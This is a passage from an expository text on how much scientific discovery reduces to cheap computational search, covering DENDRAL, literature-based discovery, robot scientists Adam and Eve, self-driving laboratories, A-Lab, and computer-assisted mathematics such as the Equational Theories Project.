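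The new rules were for ketoandrostanes, steroids with one, two or three CO groups. Nobody had published rules for how these three classes break apart. Meta-DENDRAL found eight rules for molecules with one CO group, eight for those with two and ten for those with three. Buchanan and others published the rules in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976.

In their 1980 book, Lindsay and colleagues report how well the rules picked out the right molecule. There are 55 possible ketoandrostanes with two CO groups. In tests on nine real ones, the rules ranked the right structure first in three cases and between third and sixteenth in the other six. There are 165 possible molecules with three CO groups, and in eight tests the right one ranked between third and twentieth. These results are far better than chance, which would put the right structure around the middle of the list on average.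 But the test molecules seem to be the same ones from which the program had learned the rules, so the figures probably overstate how well the rules would do on new molecules. The rules for molecules with one CO group did poorly, and in some cases ranked the right structure last.

Meta-DENDRAL found rules that chemists thought worth publishing, using fewer than a dozen spectra for some classes of molecule. The rules applied to one instrument and a small family of molecules, and the program expressed them in terms that people had supplied. Setting it up took less than an hour once the spectra were ready, but people could then spend weeks interpreting the results and adjusting the program.

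### Finding hypotheses in the literature

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, saw another way to use existing knowledge, by connecting findings from separate groups of papers. If one group reports that A affects B, and another reports that B plays a part in C, then A may affect C. But if hardly anyone reads both groups, nobody may have noticed. Swanson called such connections undiscovered public knowledge, and the search for them is now called literature-based discovery.

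Swanson's 1986 example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients often had unusually viscous blood, and papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous. King notes that no publication directly connected fish oil with Raynaud's. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help patients.

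Swanson found this link largely by reading. Later, he and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith, which lists the terms that two sets of papers share. Scanning a million paper titles of ten words each, at 100 operations per word, takes 10⁹ operations, or a thousandth of a second on the workstation.

A program can easily join published findings into chains, but many of the chains will be worthless. If fish oil affects 50 things that papers mention, and each of those has a reported connection with 200 conditions, there are 10,000 chains from fish oil to some condition. Even if four out of five published links are true, both links in a chain will be true only 64 per cent of the time, assuming their errors are independent. And even when both links are true, fish oil may not treat the condition. Viscous blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, or fish oil might thin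 the blood too little to matter.

Only a trial could settle whether Swanson was right that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a double-blind trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but didn't help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease. So Swanson's guess was at least partly right, though the evidence is weak because the trial had only 32 patients, divided by treatment and by type of disease.

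We can't learn how often such guesses are right from one good example, or from the usual tests of literature-based discovery programs. Some tests check whether a program can rediscover Swanson's own links from older papers, which is like testing BACON on Kepler's law. Others give the program only papers published before a certain date and count how many of the pairs of terms it proposes appear together in later papers. But two terms can appear together in a paper that reports no effect, and a true link may go unmentioned because nobody has tested it. To learn what share of the proposals is true, researchers would have to test a representative sample, including those that look uninteresting.

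### Where the work went

In DENDRAL and in Swanson's method, producing hypotheses took very little computation. The steps before and after took more effort. DENDRAL's search lasted minutes, but people spent thousands of hours putting its knowledge into usable form, work that a later section examines.

Part of the reason is that much of the knowledge wasn't written down. Buchanan and colleagues found no organized theory of mass spectrometry to copy from a textbook, only general principles and many exceptions that specialists carried in their heads. The finished system had only about 50 rules for interpreting spectra. The OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* still lists extracting and representing knowledge among the main bottlenecks in automating science. Adam, the robot scientist in the next section, could generate its own hypotheses about yeast because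 people had put the relevant biology into logical form. Language models can now take ideas from ordinary text, which avoids much of this labour but adds the cost of training the model.

Wrong hypotheses also take work to reject. DENDRAL had an unusually good filter because it could compare each candidate with a spectrum the chemist already had. When several candidates matched the spectrum, someone had to do more laboratory work to choose between them. Literature-based discovery has no comparable filter. A program can produce a hypothesis in a fraction of a second, but rejecting it may require a clinical trial.

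Both methods also leave most of a research project to people. *Computational models of scientific discovery* (Kocabas, 1991) points out that even with Meta-DENDRAL added, the system only evaluated data and formed hypotheses. Chemists still chose the compound, purified it and ran the instrument.

### What chemists use now

Chemists never widely adopted DENDRAL. After more than 15 years of academic work, Stanford licensed the programs to a company that sold software to chemists, but only a few laboratories used the whole system. Lindsay and colleagues offer several guesses about why. The software was expensive and took time to learn, many chemists didn't know about it, and others didn't think they needed a complete list of structures. For routine jobs, such as identifying a known poison, it was often easier to look up the spectrum in a library. By 1993 the complete package no longer ran, because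 nobody had maintained it.

Parts of it lasted longer. Drug companies used its methods for matching pieces of molecules to search their compound collections. Its design, which kept knowledge separate from the program that applied it, became standard for expert systems, starting with MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics.

Current software for computer-assisted structure elucidation, such as ACD/Structure Elucidator, still uses DENDRAL's basic procedure. These programs derive constraints from data, generate the structures that satisfy them, and rank the results by comparing predicted and measured spectra. They rely mainly on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives more direct evidence than a mass spectrum about which atoms are near each other. Better measurements therefore provide some of the information that DENDRAL's developers had to encode as rules. When chemists have only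 a mass spectrum, as often happens with traces of a substance in blood or soil, they usually still start by looking for a match in a library of known spectra.

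## Can a program choose and run experiments cheaply?

When DENDRAL found several structures that matched a spectrum, a chemist had to devise and run an experiment to tell them apart. Since 2004 researchers have built closed-loop machines, in which a program picks an experiment, a robot runs it, and the program uses the result to pick the next one. Choosing an experiment takes very little computation, but running it still takes hours or days, so a good program helps mainly by reducing the number of experiments.

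### Which experiment should come next?

Suppose a strain of yeast won't grow because it lacks one gene, and a biologist has eight equally likely hypotheses about what the gene does. The biologist can test them by adding a nutrient and seeing whether the yeast grows. One nutrient costs £10, and only one hypothesis predicts that it will restore growth. Another costs £30, and four hypotheses predict that it will. Later tests will cost £100 each on average.

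The £10 test looks like a bargain, but seven times out of eight it rules out a single hypothesis, while the £30 test always rules out four. King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give a formula for weighing price against information. The expected cost of starting with a given test is about

C + p × m × J₁ + (1 − p) × m × J₂

where C is the price of the test, p is the probability that the yeast grows, and m is the average price of the remaining tests. J₁ and J₂ estimate how many more tests the biologist will need if the yeast grows and if it doesn't. For n equally likely hypotheses, the estimate is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up. It is 0 for one hypothesis, 2 for four and 3 for seven.

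The £10 test has a one-in-eight chance of settling the matter and a seven-in-eight chance of leaving about three more tests to do. Its expected cost is 10 + 7/8 × 100 × 3, or £272.50. The £30 test leaves about two more tests either way, so its expected cost is 30 + 100 × 2, or £230. The biologist should therefore buy the more expensive nutrient.

The formula is a heuristic that looks one test ahead. Finding the cheapest complete plan is NP-hard, like symbolic regression. Even with this heuristic, the program needs a model of the yeast to predict the result of each test under each hypothesis.

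### The Robot Scientist of 2004

Ross King's group at Aberystwyth in Wales built the Robot Scientist, the first machine to use this method on real experiments. It investigated the chain of reactions by which yeast makes three amino acids. Each reaction needs its own enzyme, a protein that speeds it up, and yeast builds each enzyme from instructions in its genes. A strain that lacks one of these genes can't complete the chain, and may not grow until someone adds a chemical that is normally made after the blocked reaction. The chemicals that restore growth therefore show roughly which reaction is blocked.

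The group wrote out the chain as a set of logical statements. The program could use these to deduce whether a given strain would grow with a given chemical, and to work backwards from a failure to grow to the reactions that might be missing.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the test. The robot had eight strains, each lacking one gene, and nine chemicals that it could add singly or in pairs. That made 45 possible experiments per strain and 360 in all, which would have taken more than 180 days. The group limited the test to five rounds, or ten days, because simulations had shown that five were enough for most strains.

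According to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), choosing experiments by expected cost was a third as expensive as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as expensive as choosing at random. It also did about as well as the human participants, who were graduate students, according to Scientific American.

The hundredfold saving is less impressive than it sounds, because any strategy that avoided one expensive chemical, phosphoenolpyruvate, would have saved most of the money. It cost 9,375 units on the group's price scale, while the other eight chemicals cost between 10 and 633. One in five of the possible experiments used it, so a randomly chosen experiment cost about 2,100 units on average, of which nearly 1,900 went on that chemical. The comparison with the cheapest-first rule is fairer, but it also depends on the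 set-up. In an earlier simulation by the same group, always choosing the cheapest experiment cost less than the more elaborate method.

The robot rediscovered facts that biologists already knew. For five of the eight strains, it couldn't narrow the candidates to one enzyme because the laboratory lacked the chemicals needed to tell them apart. The growth readings had about 25 per cent noise, mostly because the room wasn't sterile and plates contaminated one another. A person had to carry the plates to and from the incubator.

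### Adam

King's next robot, Adam, could work for days with little help and looked for facts that nobody knew. The group planned to spend £450,000 on the hardware and took more than six months to agree on its specification with the manufacturers. Adam had a freezer full of yeast strains, three robot arms, three incubators and two machines for measuring growth. It could start a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days.

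The four personal computers often mentioned in accounts of Adam only controlled its robotics, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010). A separate server held the model of yeast, produced the hypotheses, planned the experiments and analysed the results.

Adam worked on orphan enzymes, which biologists believe yeast has without knowing which genes encode them. Its logical model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, whereas the 2004 model had about ten reactions. The *Supporting Online Material* to the 2009 paper on Adam reports that the earlier, purely logical method of generating hypotheses was too inefficient for a model this large.

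The group replaced it with a heuristic based on evolution. Genes that descend from a common ancestor have similar sequences and often have similar functions, so a yeast gene that resembles a rat gene for some enzyme may encode the same enzyme. Adam found an orphan enzyme that yeast seemed to need for growth, looked up genes for that enzyme in other species, and searched the yeast genome for the closest matches. Adam tested 20 hypotheses, out of the 15,600 possible pairings of the model's 1,200 genes with the 13 enzymes it investigated.

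Three of the 20 concerned an enzyme called 2A2OA, which helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Adam's database listed only one gene for it, from a rat, and three yeast genes resembled that gene. If one of them encodes 2A2OA, then adding lysine, or a chemical close to it in the chain, should affect growth differently in a strain without that gene than in ordinary yeast.

The differences were small, so Adam needed careful statistics. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss stops yeast from growing altogether, and 14 of Adam's 20 candidate genes have close relatives elsewhere in the genome that may partly replace them. Adam grew both strains with and without the added chemical, repeated each of the four combinations 24 times on a 96-well plate, and arranged them so that conditions at the edge of the plate wouldn't favour one strain. A program then tested whether it could tell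 the two strains apart by how they responded to the chemical. Adam recorded 6.7 million measurements in total.

| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Growth data supported it, and nobody had earlier evidence | 12 |
| Growth data supported it, and biologists already had strong evidence | 5 |
| Growth data supported it, but it is probably wrong | 1 |
| Growth data gave weak support, but other evidence shows it is right | 1 |
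| Growth data gave weak support, with no strong evidence elsewhere | 1 |

Adam treated the six enzymes with strong earlier evidence as orphans because its database was incomplete. This accident let the group check the method, and the growth data clearly supported five of the six.

The group counted a hypothesis as supported if chance alone would produce such a clear difference less than 5 per cent of the time. With 20 hypotheses, one false positive would be unsurprising. Eight of the 12 new findings also meet a stricter threshold of 0.25 per cent, which allows for the number of tests.

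People then directly checked three hypotheses about 2A2OA. They purified the proteins that the three genes encode and found that each catalyzed the expected reaction. They also made strains that lacked two of the genes, and one of these combinations killed the yeast, as one might expect if the two genes do the same job. A public database had already linked one of the three genes to 2A2OA, so they directly checked only two of the 12 new findings. Both had missed the stricter threshold, which suggests that it was too strict.

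The probable error is more worrying. Adam proposed that the gene YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 chemicals it tested had the predicted kind of effect, and the statistical evidence was among the strongest in the study. But biologists have good evidence that YIL033C helps to control other enzymes, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam couldn't propose this explanation because its model contained reactions but no control mechanisms. More growth tests of the same kind would only have added support for the glutaminase hypothesis. The gene might do both jobs, but nobody had shown this.

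The narrow model was also one reason Adam worked. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* that a theory with fewer kinds of facts kept the reasoning manageable and produced only hypotheses that Adam's equipment could test. With a richer model, Adam might have caught the mistake about YIL033C, but it would also have suggested many experiments it couldn't do.

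### Eve and Bayesian optimization

Eve, the group's third robot, looked for drugs by testing compounds on yeast (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*). To find a drug against malaria, the group replaced a yeast gene with its counterpart from the malaria parasite in one strain and with the human version in another. A compound that slows the growth of the strain with the parasite gene, but not the one with the human gene, is worth testing further. Engineering each test took about one person-month and cost about $15,000.

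Drug companies usually test every compound in a library. Eve could instead test a random part of the library, learn which chemical structures tended to work, and use this to choose which others to test. It chose compounds with high predicted activity and ones whose activity was hard to predict. This is a form of Bayesian optimization, which many automated laboratories now use to search for good recipes or materials.

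In a simplified example of one step, a robot is looking for the oven temperature that gives the highest yield of some material. Before any tests, its program predicts a yield of 50 per cent at every temperature, with an uncertainty of 10 points. The robot bakes one sample at 600 degrees and gets 70 per cent. For any other temperature, the program now predicts a yield of 50 + 20r per cent, with an uncertainty of 10 × √(1 − r²) points, where r is the correlation between the yield at that temperature and the yield at 600 degrees. The correlation is high when the two temperatures are close together.

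| Temperature | r | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Prediction + 2 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620° | 0.9 | 68 | 4.4 | 76.7 |
| 700° | 0.6 | 62 | 8 | 78 |
| 1,000° | 0 | 50 | 10 | 70 |

The robot bakes its next sample at 700 degrees. The yield will probably be lower than at 620 degrees, but it has a better chance of being much higher. If the robot counted the uncertainty once instead of twice, it would choose 620 degrees. People have to set this balance between trying something new and refining what already works, and choose how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

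To estimate how much Eve could save by choosing which compounds to test, Williams and colleagues tested all 14,400 compounds in a library, then used the results to simulate Eve's choices. They counted the money saved on untested compounds and subtracted the value of any missed drugs and the cost of the extra rounds. In their example, the best policy was to test between a third and a half of the library. This saved little time, because Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day, so testing the whole library took less than a day and a half. The method would save much more time with a library of a million compounds, and more money if the compounds were expensive.

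Eve's best-known result came from testing every compound in a library of about 1,600 approved drugs, which Williams and colleagues considered too small for intelligent selection. TNP-470, which researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocked an enzyme of one malaria parasite at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. The discovery depended mostly on having a good test and a robot to repeat it. A later enzyme test confirmed the effect, but that is still a long way from a treatment for malaria.

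### How much faster are self-driving laboratories?

Self-driving laboratories apply the same kind of loop to chemistry, materials and biology, within a range of experiments that people have set. The usual measure of their benefit is the acceleration factor. If random choices need 600 experiments to reach a target and the program needs 100, the factor is 6. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a median factor of 6 in the literature it reviewed.

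The factor varied widely and tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust. This makes sense, because two settings with ten levels each give 100 recipes, while six give a million. Random choices make no use of earlier results, which is a bigger disadvantage as the number of recipes grows.

Some studies instead compare the best result after a fixed number of experiments. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), strategies that used information about crystal structure were expected to find values 1.8 to 2 times as high as those from random sampling after 100 rounds. This ratio doesn't measure how much faster the strategies work, since later improvements may be much harder to find than early ones.

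Few chemists choose recipes at random, so comparisons with random sampling probably overstate the gain over a competent person. The Robot Scientist's advantage was a hundredfold over random selection but threefold over a simple, sensible rule. Even so, a factor of 6 is substantial, because at one experiment a day it reduces 20 months of work to a little over three.

### What did A-Lab make?

Running experiments quickly is useful only if the results are interpreted correctly. The most disputed case is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. King describes it as combining computed predictions, knowledge from the literature, robotics and automated analysis. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

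A-Lab's targets were crystals that calculations had predicted would be stable. Some of those calculations came from Google DeepMind, whose GNoME model predicted a very large number of new crystals. A-Lab mixed powders, baked them, and measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. A program compared the scattering pattern with the one expected for the target. If the match was poor, A-Lab tried another recipe.

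In 2024 a group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the automated analysis was poor. The predictions also placed each element in its own positions in the crystal, whereas similar elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

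Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. This defence is reasonable for the robotics, because A-Lab planned and carried out a long series of syntheses with little help. But the headline number was a count of claimed new compounds, which depended on the evaluator. As with Adam and YIL033C, the program accepted an explanation that matched its data because the better one wasn't among the candidates.

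### The Chalmers yeast system

King later moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where Eve now also does research on yeast. In September 2026 the university announced an "AI scientist" that combines Eve's robotics with logical reasoning and a language model. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues had published the details a few months earlier in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026).

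The system started from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. A logic program searched it for patterns, such as groups of genes whose loss makes yeast sensitive to the same chemical. A statistical model then linked these patterns to measured levels of amino acids in yeast strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, typically that changing the amount of an amino acid would change how well yeast survives a harmful chemical.

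For selected hypotheses, OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o wrote several experimental plans, chose the best one and turned it into instructions for the machines. The robots grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared samples for a mass spectrometer, which measured what had built up inside the cells.

Brunnsåker and colleagues evaluated nine hypotheses, one of them using only data they already had. Three correctly predicted the effect on the yeast. Arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made a compound called spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid. The arginine experiment was the only one in which the added substance also built up inside the cells as predicted, so the reasoning behind the other two successes may be wrong.

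Three correct predictions out of nine is no better than guessing would do on average if more growth, less growth and no clear change were equally likely. The failures were still informative. Lysine was expected to make yeast more vulnerable to concentrated sugar, but it protected the yeast instead. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from another failure. When glutamate didn't affect yeast in formic acid as predicted, the system searched the data from that experiment for substances associated with better growth. Aminoadipate ranked highest among those the laboratory had in stock.

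The language model is the only part of the system that isn't cheap, if its training is counted. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that ordinary programs with fixed rules could have done some of its work, but would take time and experts to develop. So the language model mostly saved set-up work. The model struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes confused an increase with a decrease.

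### The cost of choosing and the cost of running

The next table gives rough estimates of the computation each choice takes. The estimate for the Robot Scientist assumes 18 hypotheses, 45 experiments and a million operations to predict the result of each experiment under each hypothesis. The estimate for Adam assumes comparing one protein with all of the roughly 6,000 yeast proteins, at 2.5 million operations per comparison. The estimate for Eve assumes fitting 1,000 weights to results from 4,800 compounds. The last row assumes 1,000 earlier results, for which the main calculation in Bayesian optimization takes about 1,000³ operations.

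| Machine | Operations to choose | Time on a workstation | Time in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Scientist | 8 × 10^8 | 0.001 seconds | 2 days per round |
| Adam | 1.5 × 10^10 | 0.015 seconds | Up to 5 days per growth test |
| Eve | 5 × 10^9 | 0.005 seconds | Half a day for 4,800 compounds |
| Self-driving laboratory | 10^9 | 0.001 seconds | Hours or days per experiment |

Choosing an experiment is a search that takes little computation, and this would be true even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand. For Adam and the Robot Scientist, the computer would have been idle nearly all the time while the yeast grew.

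A program can predict the results of experiments much faster than a robot can run them. King and colleagues calculated that testing each of yeast's 6,000 genes with every pair of 500 chemicals would take 1.5 billion experiments. If each prediction took a million operations, a workstation could predict all the results in 25 minutes, but Adam would need about 4,100 years to run the experiments at a thousand a day.

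Better choices can't close a gap of that size, so laboratories also try to get results faster. Gower and colleagues describe Genesis, a robot under construction at Chalmers with 1,000 tiny, computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast; most biology laboratories have fewer than ten. Running experiments side by side produces more results per day, but each culture still takes as long to grow. Individual experiments are much faster in some other fields. King and colleagues were also working on controlling chemical reactions with laser pulses, where an experiment takes about a second instead of a day.

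A program can sometimes avoid the cost of a new experiment by using existing data. The Chalmers system identified a control from an earlier experiment that could test one of its nine hypotheses, about proline and formic acid. The data didn't support the hypothesis, and the laboratory saved a 20-hour run. This only worked because the system had recorded exactly what was in each well.

### What people still do

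Brunnsåker and colleagues state that the Chalmers system isn't fully automated. People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally moved plates between machines, and carried files between computers that weren't on the same network. They also checked every proposed experiment for safety before the robots could run it. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), makes the system sound more independent than it is.

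Most of these jobs need no scientific insight, and better equipment could take over many of them, but they still require people on site. Adam could run for a few days on its own, but the group still recommended having a technician nearby. Sparkes and colleagues note that people are better at spotting a faulty instrument, a flawed plastic plate or a plate that a robot has put in the wrong place. In 2010 they didn't consider their robots cost-effective compared with human scientists, though they expected costs to fall.

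People also set up the search that each loop ran. They decided that Adam should study orphan enzymes, engineered the yeast for Eve's drug tests, and chose which facts went into the Chalmers database. Williams and colleagues write that once Eve's task was defined, the machine needed no further intellectual help. King said in 2026 that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities and working out what the results mean more broadly.

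## How much of mathematics yields to cheap search?

The robots in the last section spent most of their time waiting for yeast to grow, and both Adam and A-Lab accepted wrong explanations that fit their data. Mathematics avoids both problems because a computer can test a proposed proof or counterexample without a laboratory and without noise. If a program fails to solve a mathematical problem, the cause must be the search or the set-up work before it, so mathematics is a clean test of how much research is cheap search.

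Counterexamples are usually the easiest mathematical results to check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can confirm with a calculator.

Proofs take longer, but a computer can check them too if someone writes them in a formal language. The most popular is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. If the machine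 did 10^12 operations a second, the check took under 1.7 × 10^15 operations, less than 0.2 per cent of the limit for cheap search.

Lean only checks that a proof establishes a given statement, so people still have to make sure the statement is the right one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and that two programs confirmed Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Checkers can also have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bug reports that year, when AI models became good at finding bugs. Mathematicians therefore run several independently written checkers on an important proof.

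### Three early computer proofs

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with about 1,200 hours of computer time. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. The computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. Appel and Haken had spent years finding a suitable list, doing much of the work by hand.

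In the 1930s Herbert Robbins posed what became known as the Robbins problem, which was whether three equations he proposed imply the rest of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they do, after a search of about eight days. The proof also depended on earlier work by Steve Winker, who had shown that it would be enough to derive one of a few simpler conditions. EQP derived one of those.

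The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that you can do this for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Their program split the problem into about a million parts and ruled out huge batches of colourings at once. It took two days on 800 processor cores.

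The next table gives estimates of the computation, based on an assumed speed for each processor of 3 million operations a second in 1976, 100 million in 1996 and 10 billion in 2016.

| Problem | Computing time | Operations | Time on a current workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (1976) | 1,200 hours | 1.3 × 10^13 | 13 seconds |
| Robbins problem (1996) | 8 days | 7 × 10^13 | 1 minute |
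| Boolean Pythagorean triples (2016) | 2 days on 800 cores | 1.4 × 10^18 | 16 days |

The first two are far below the limit of 10^18 and the third is just above it. The third is also an exception to the rule that checking is easy. A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers by looking at fewer than 10,000 triples. But the proof that no colouring works for 7,825 filled almost 200 terabytes and took thousands of processor hours to check.

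We can't estimate from these successes how much of mathematics similar programs could solve, because nobody counts the problems on which they failed. To estimate it, we need a large set of problems that somebody chose before knowing which were easy.

### The Equational Theories Project

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. More than fifty people took part, many of them strangers to one another, and they checked their results in Lean. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *The Equational Theories Project*.

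The project studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation doesn't have to obey any other rules. If the set is {0, 1}, you can define a magma by choosing the four values 0◇0, 0◇1, 1◇0 and 1◇1, so there are 16 possible operations.

An equational law is an equation that must hold for all values of its variables. For example, the associative law is x◇(y◇z) = (x◇y)◇z and the commutative law is x◇y = y◇x. Suppose the only elements are 0 and 1, and x◇y always equals x. Both sides of the associative law then equal x, so that law holds. But 0◇1 is 0 and 1◇0 is 1, so the commutative law fails. This two-element example proves that the associative law doesn't imply the commutative law.

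There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. The project set out to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. There are 22,028,942 such pairs, and the implication holds for about 37 per cent of them.

### Which implications were easy?

Most of the true implications hold simply because the first law forces the magma to have only one element, and a magma with one element satisfies every law. For example, the right-hand side of x = y◇z doesn't mention x, so every element must equal the same thing. Bolan and colleagues found 1,496 laws that force a magma to have one element, some for much less obvious reasons. Each implies all 4,694 laws, so together they account for 1,496 × 4,694 implications, or 86 per cent of the true ones.

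Many other implications follow from those already proved. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Swapping the two sides of every ◇ in both laws of a true implication also gives a true implication. The project therefore had to prove only 10,657 implications directly, or 0.13 per cent of the true ones.

Automated theorem provers such as Prover9 and Vampire could find these proofs. They assume that the first law holds and the second fails, then combine equations until they reach a contradiction. If an implication is true, a proof by repeated substitution always exists, though it may be very long. With its default settings, Prover9 can prove everything that follows from a given law in at most a second, except for two laws and their mirror images. That comes to about 80 minutes on one processor for all 4,694 laws, or roughly 5 × 10^13 operations.

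A prover can't settle the false implications this way. If it finds no proof, the implication may be false or the proof may be out of reach, and no method can tell which in every case. To refute an implication, the project needed a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second, and magmas with small operation tables worked very well for this.

| What refuted the implication | False implications | Share of false implications |
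|---|---|---|
| Tables with up to three elements | 13,345,053 | 96.3% |
| Tables with four elements | 287,513 | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 222,791 | 1.6% |

The second row is Bolan and colleagues' total for all tables with up to four elements, minus the first row. Their own figure for four elements, 415,293, is higher and doesn't fit that total, so the last two rows could be wrong by about a percentage point.

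There are 19,699 tables with two or three elements. Testing all 4,694 laws on each of them refuted 96 per cent of the false implications and takes at most about 3 × 10^11 look-ups, which the 1970 machine from the first section could have done in just over three days. The full search up to four elements covered 4.3 billion tables and took 165 processor hours. At 10 billion operations a second, that is 6 × 10^15 operations, or 0.6 per cent of the limit.

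Exhaustive search takes very little computation up to four elements but is infeasible at five. Five elements give about 3 × 10^17 tables. Skipping equivalent tables reduces the work by a factor of about 240, but at the speed of the earlier search, one processor would still need more than 5,000 years, or around 1.7 × 10^21 operations.

The project looked for larger counterexamples by searching only tables of a promising kind. The law x = y◇(((x◇y)◇x)◇y), for example, doesn't imply x = x◇x. One counterexample has the elements 0 to 10, and x◇y is the remainder when you divide x + 7y by 11. There are about 10^126 tables with eleven elements, but only 121 have the form ax + by modulo 11, so a program can try them all instantly. Heuristics narrowed DENDRAL's search in the same way, except that here nothing in the problem guarantees that a table of this form will work.

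### What was left?

On 16 October 2024, 362 implications were still open. That is 16 in every million.

At least 820 of the false implications hold in every finite magma, so no search through finite tables could have refuted them. They hold there because finite sets have properties that infinite sets can lack. For example, if a function from a finite set to itself never sends two elements to the same place, it must reach every element. This isn't true of infinite sets. Adding one to every whole number from zero upwards never gives the same result twice, but it never gives zero.

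The project refuted many of these with what it called greedy constructions. You start with a few entries that already break the second law, then fill in the rest of an infinite table one entry at a time, adding any other entries that the first law requires. These requirements can clash. Suppose the first law is x = y◇(y◇(x◇y)), and x◇y and z◇y both equal w for two different elements x and z. Then y◇(y◇w) would have to equal both x and z. To prevent this, you add a rule that x◇y and z◇y must differ whenever x and z do. If you can find rules that prevent every clash, you can keep filling the table forever.

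Theorem provers could find many of the rules and test others, but some rules needed what Bolan and colleagues call "inspired" guesses, which the project couldn't fully automate. Lean also caught mistakes people made when they checked the rules by hand.

Perhaps two dozen false implications, about one implication in a million, needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest to refute was that x = (y◇y)◇((y◇x)◇y) implies x = x◇((x◇x)◇(x◇x)), which took several contributors several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

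The hardest implications took a much larger share of the human effort, although we can only estimate it. The project reduced the open implications to 362 in at most six and a half weeks, and finished six months later, on 14 April 2025. So at least four-fifths of its calendar time came after it had settled all but 0.002 per cent of the implications. This overstates the share of the work, because activity slowed after the first weeks and some later effort went into side projects. But if the two dozen hardest cases took even a tenth of the total effort, each took about 90,000 times as much as the average implication.

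Large language models contributed little. ChatGPT produced a useful guess at a set of rewriting rules for one law, and language models helped write code for the project's website. On the hard cases, they produced no ideas that the participants hadn't already had. The participants were using the public models of 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would surely do better.

A small neural network trained on 0.5 per cent of the pairs of laws correctly predicted the answer for 98.9 per cent of the pairs in the test set, whereas always guessing "false" would have scored 63 per cent. Training a version on 5 per cent of the pairs took less than 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, or at most about 4 × 10^16 operations. The network's predictions aren't proofs, but they could help prioritize a theorem prover's search.

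### Other laws

Tao and colleagues chose this project partly because it suited computers and large groups of people. The laws are short, a newcomer can understand them, and each implication is a separate problem. Because the project was chosen this way, its 99.999 per cent share of easy problems can't be generalized to the rest of mathematics.

A follow-up shows that the work can quickly become harder with longer laws. Its aim was to find which single laws are enough to define a group, a basic structure in algebra, in terms of division. There are 298,012,537 laws that use ◇ up to eight times. Simple tests and counterexamples ruled out all but 213. Prover9 showed that 179 work, and a further 21 work at least for finite magmas. The other 13 are unresolved. Some proofs each took 20 times as long as checking all the true implications of the main project.

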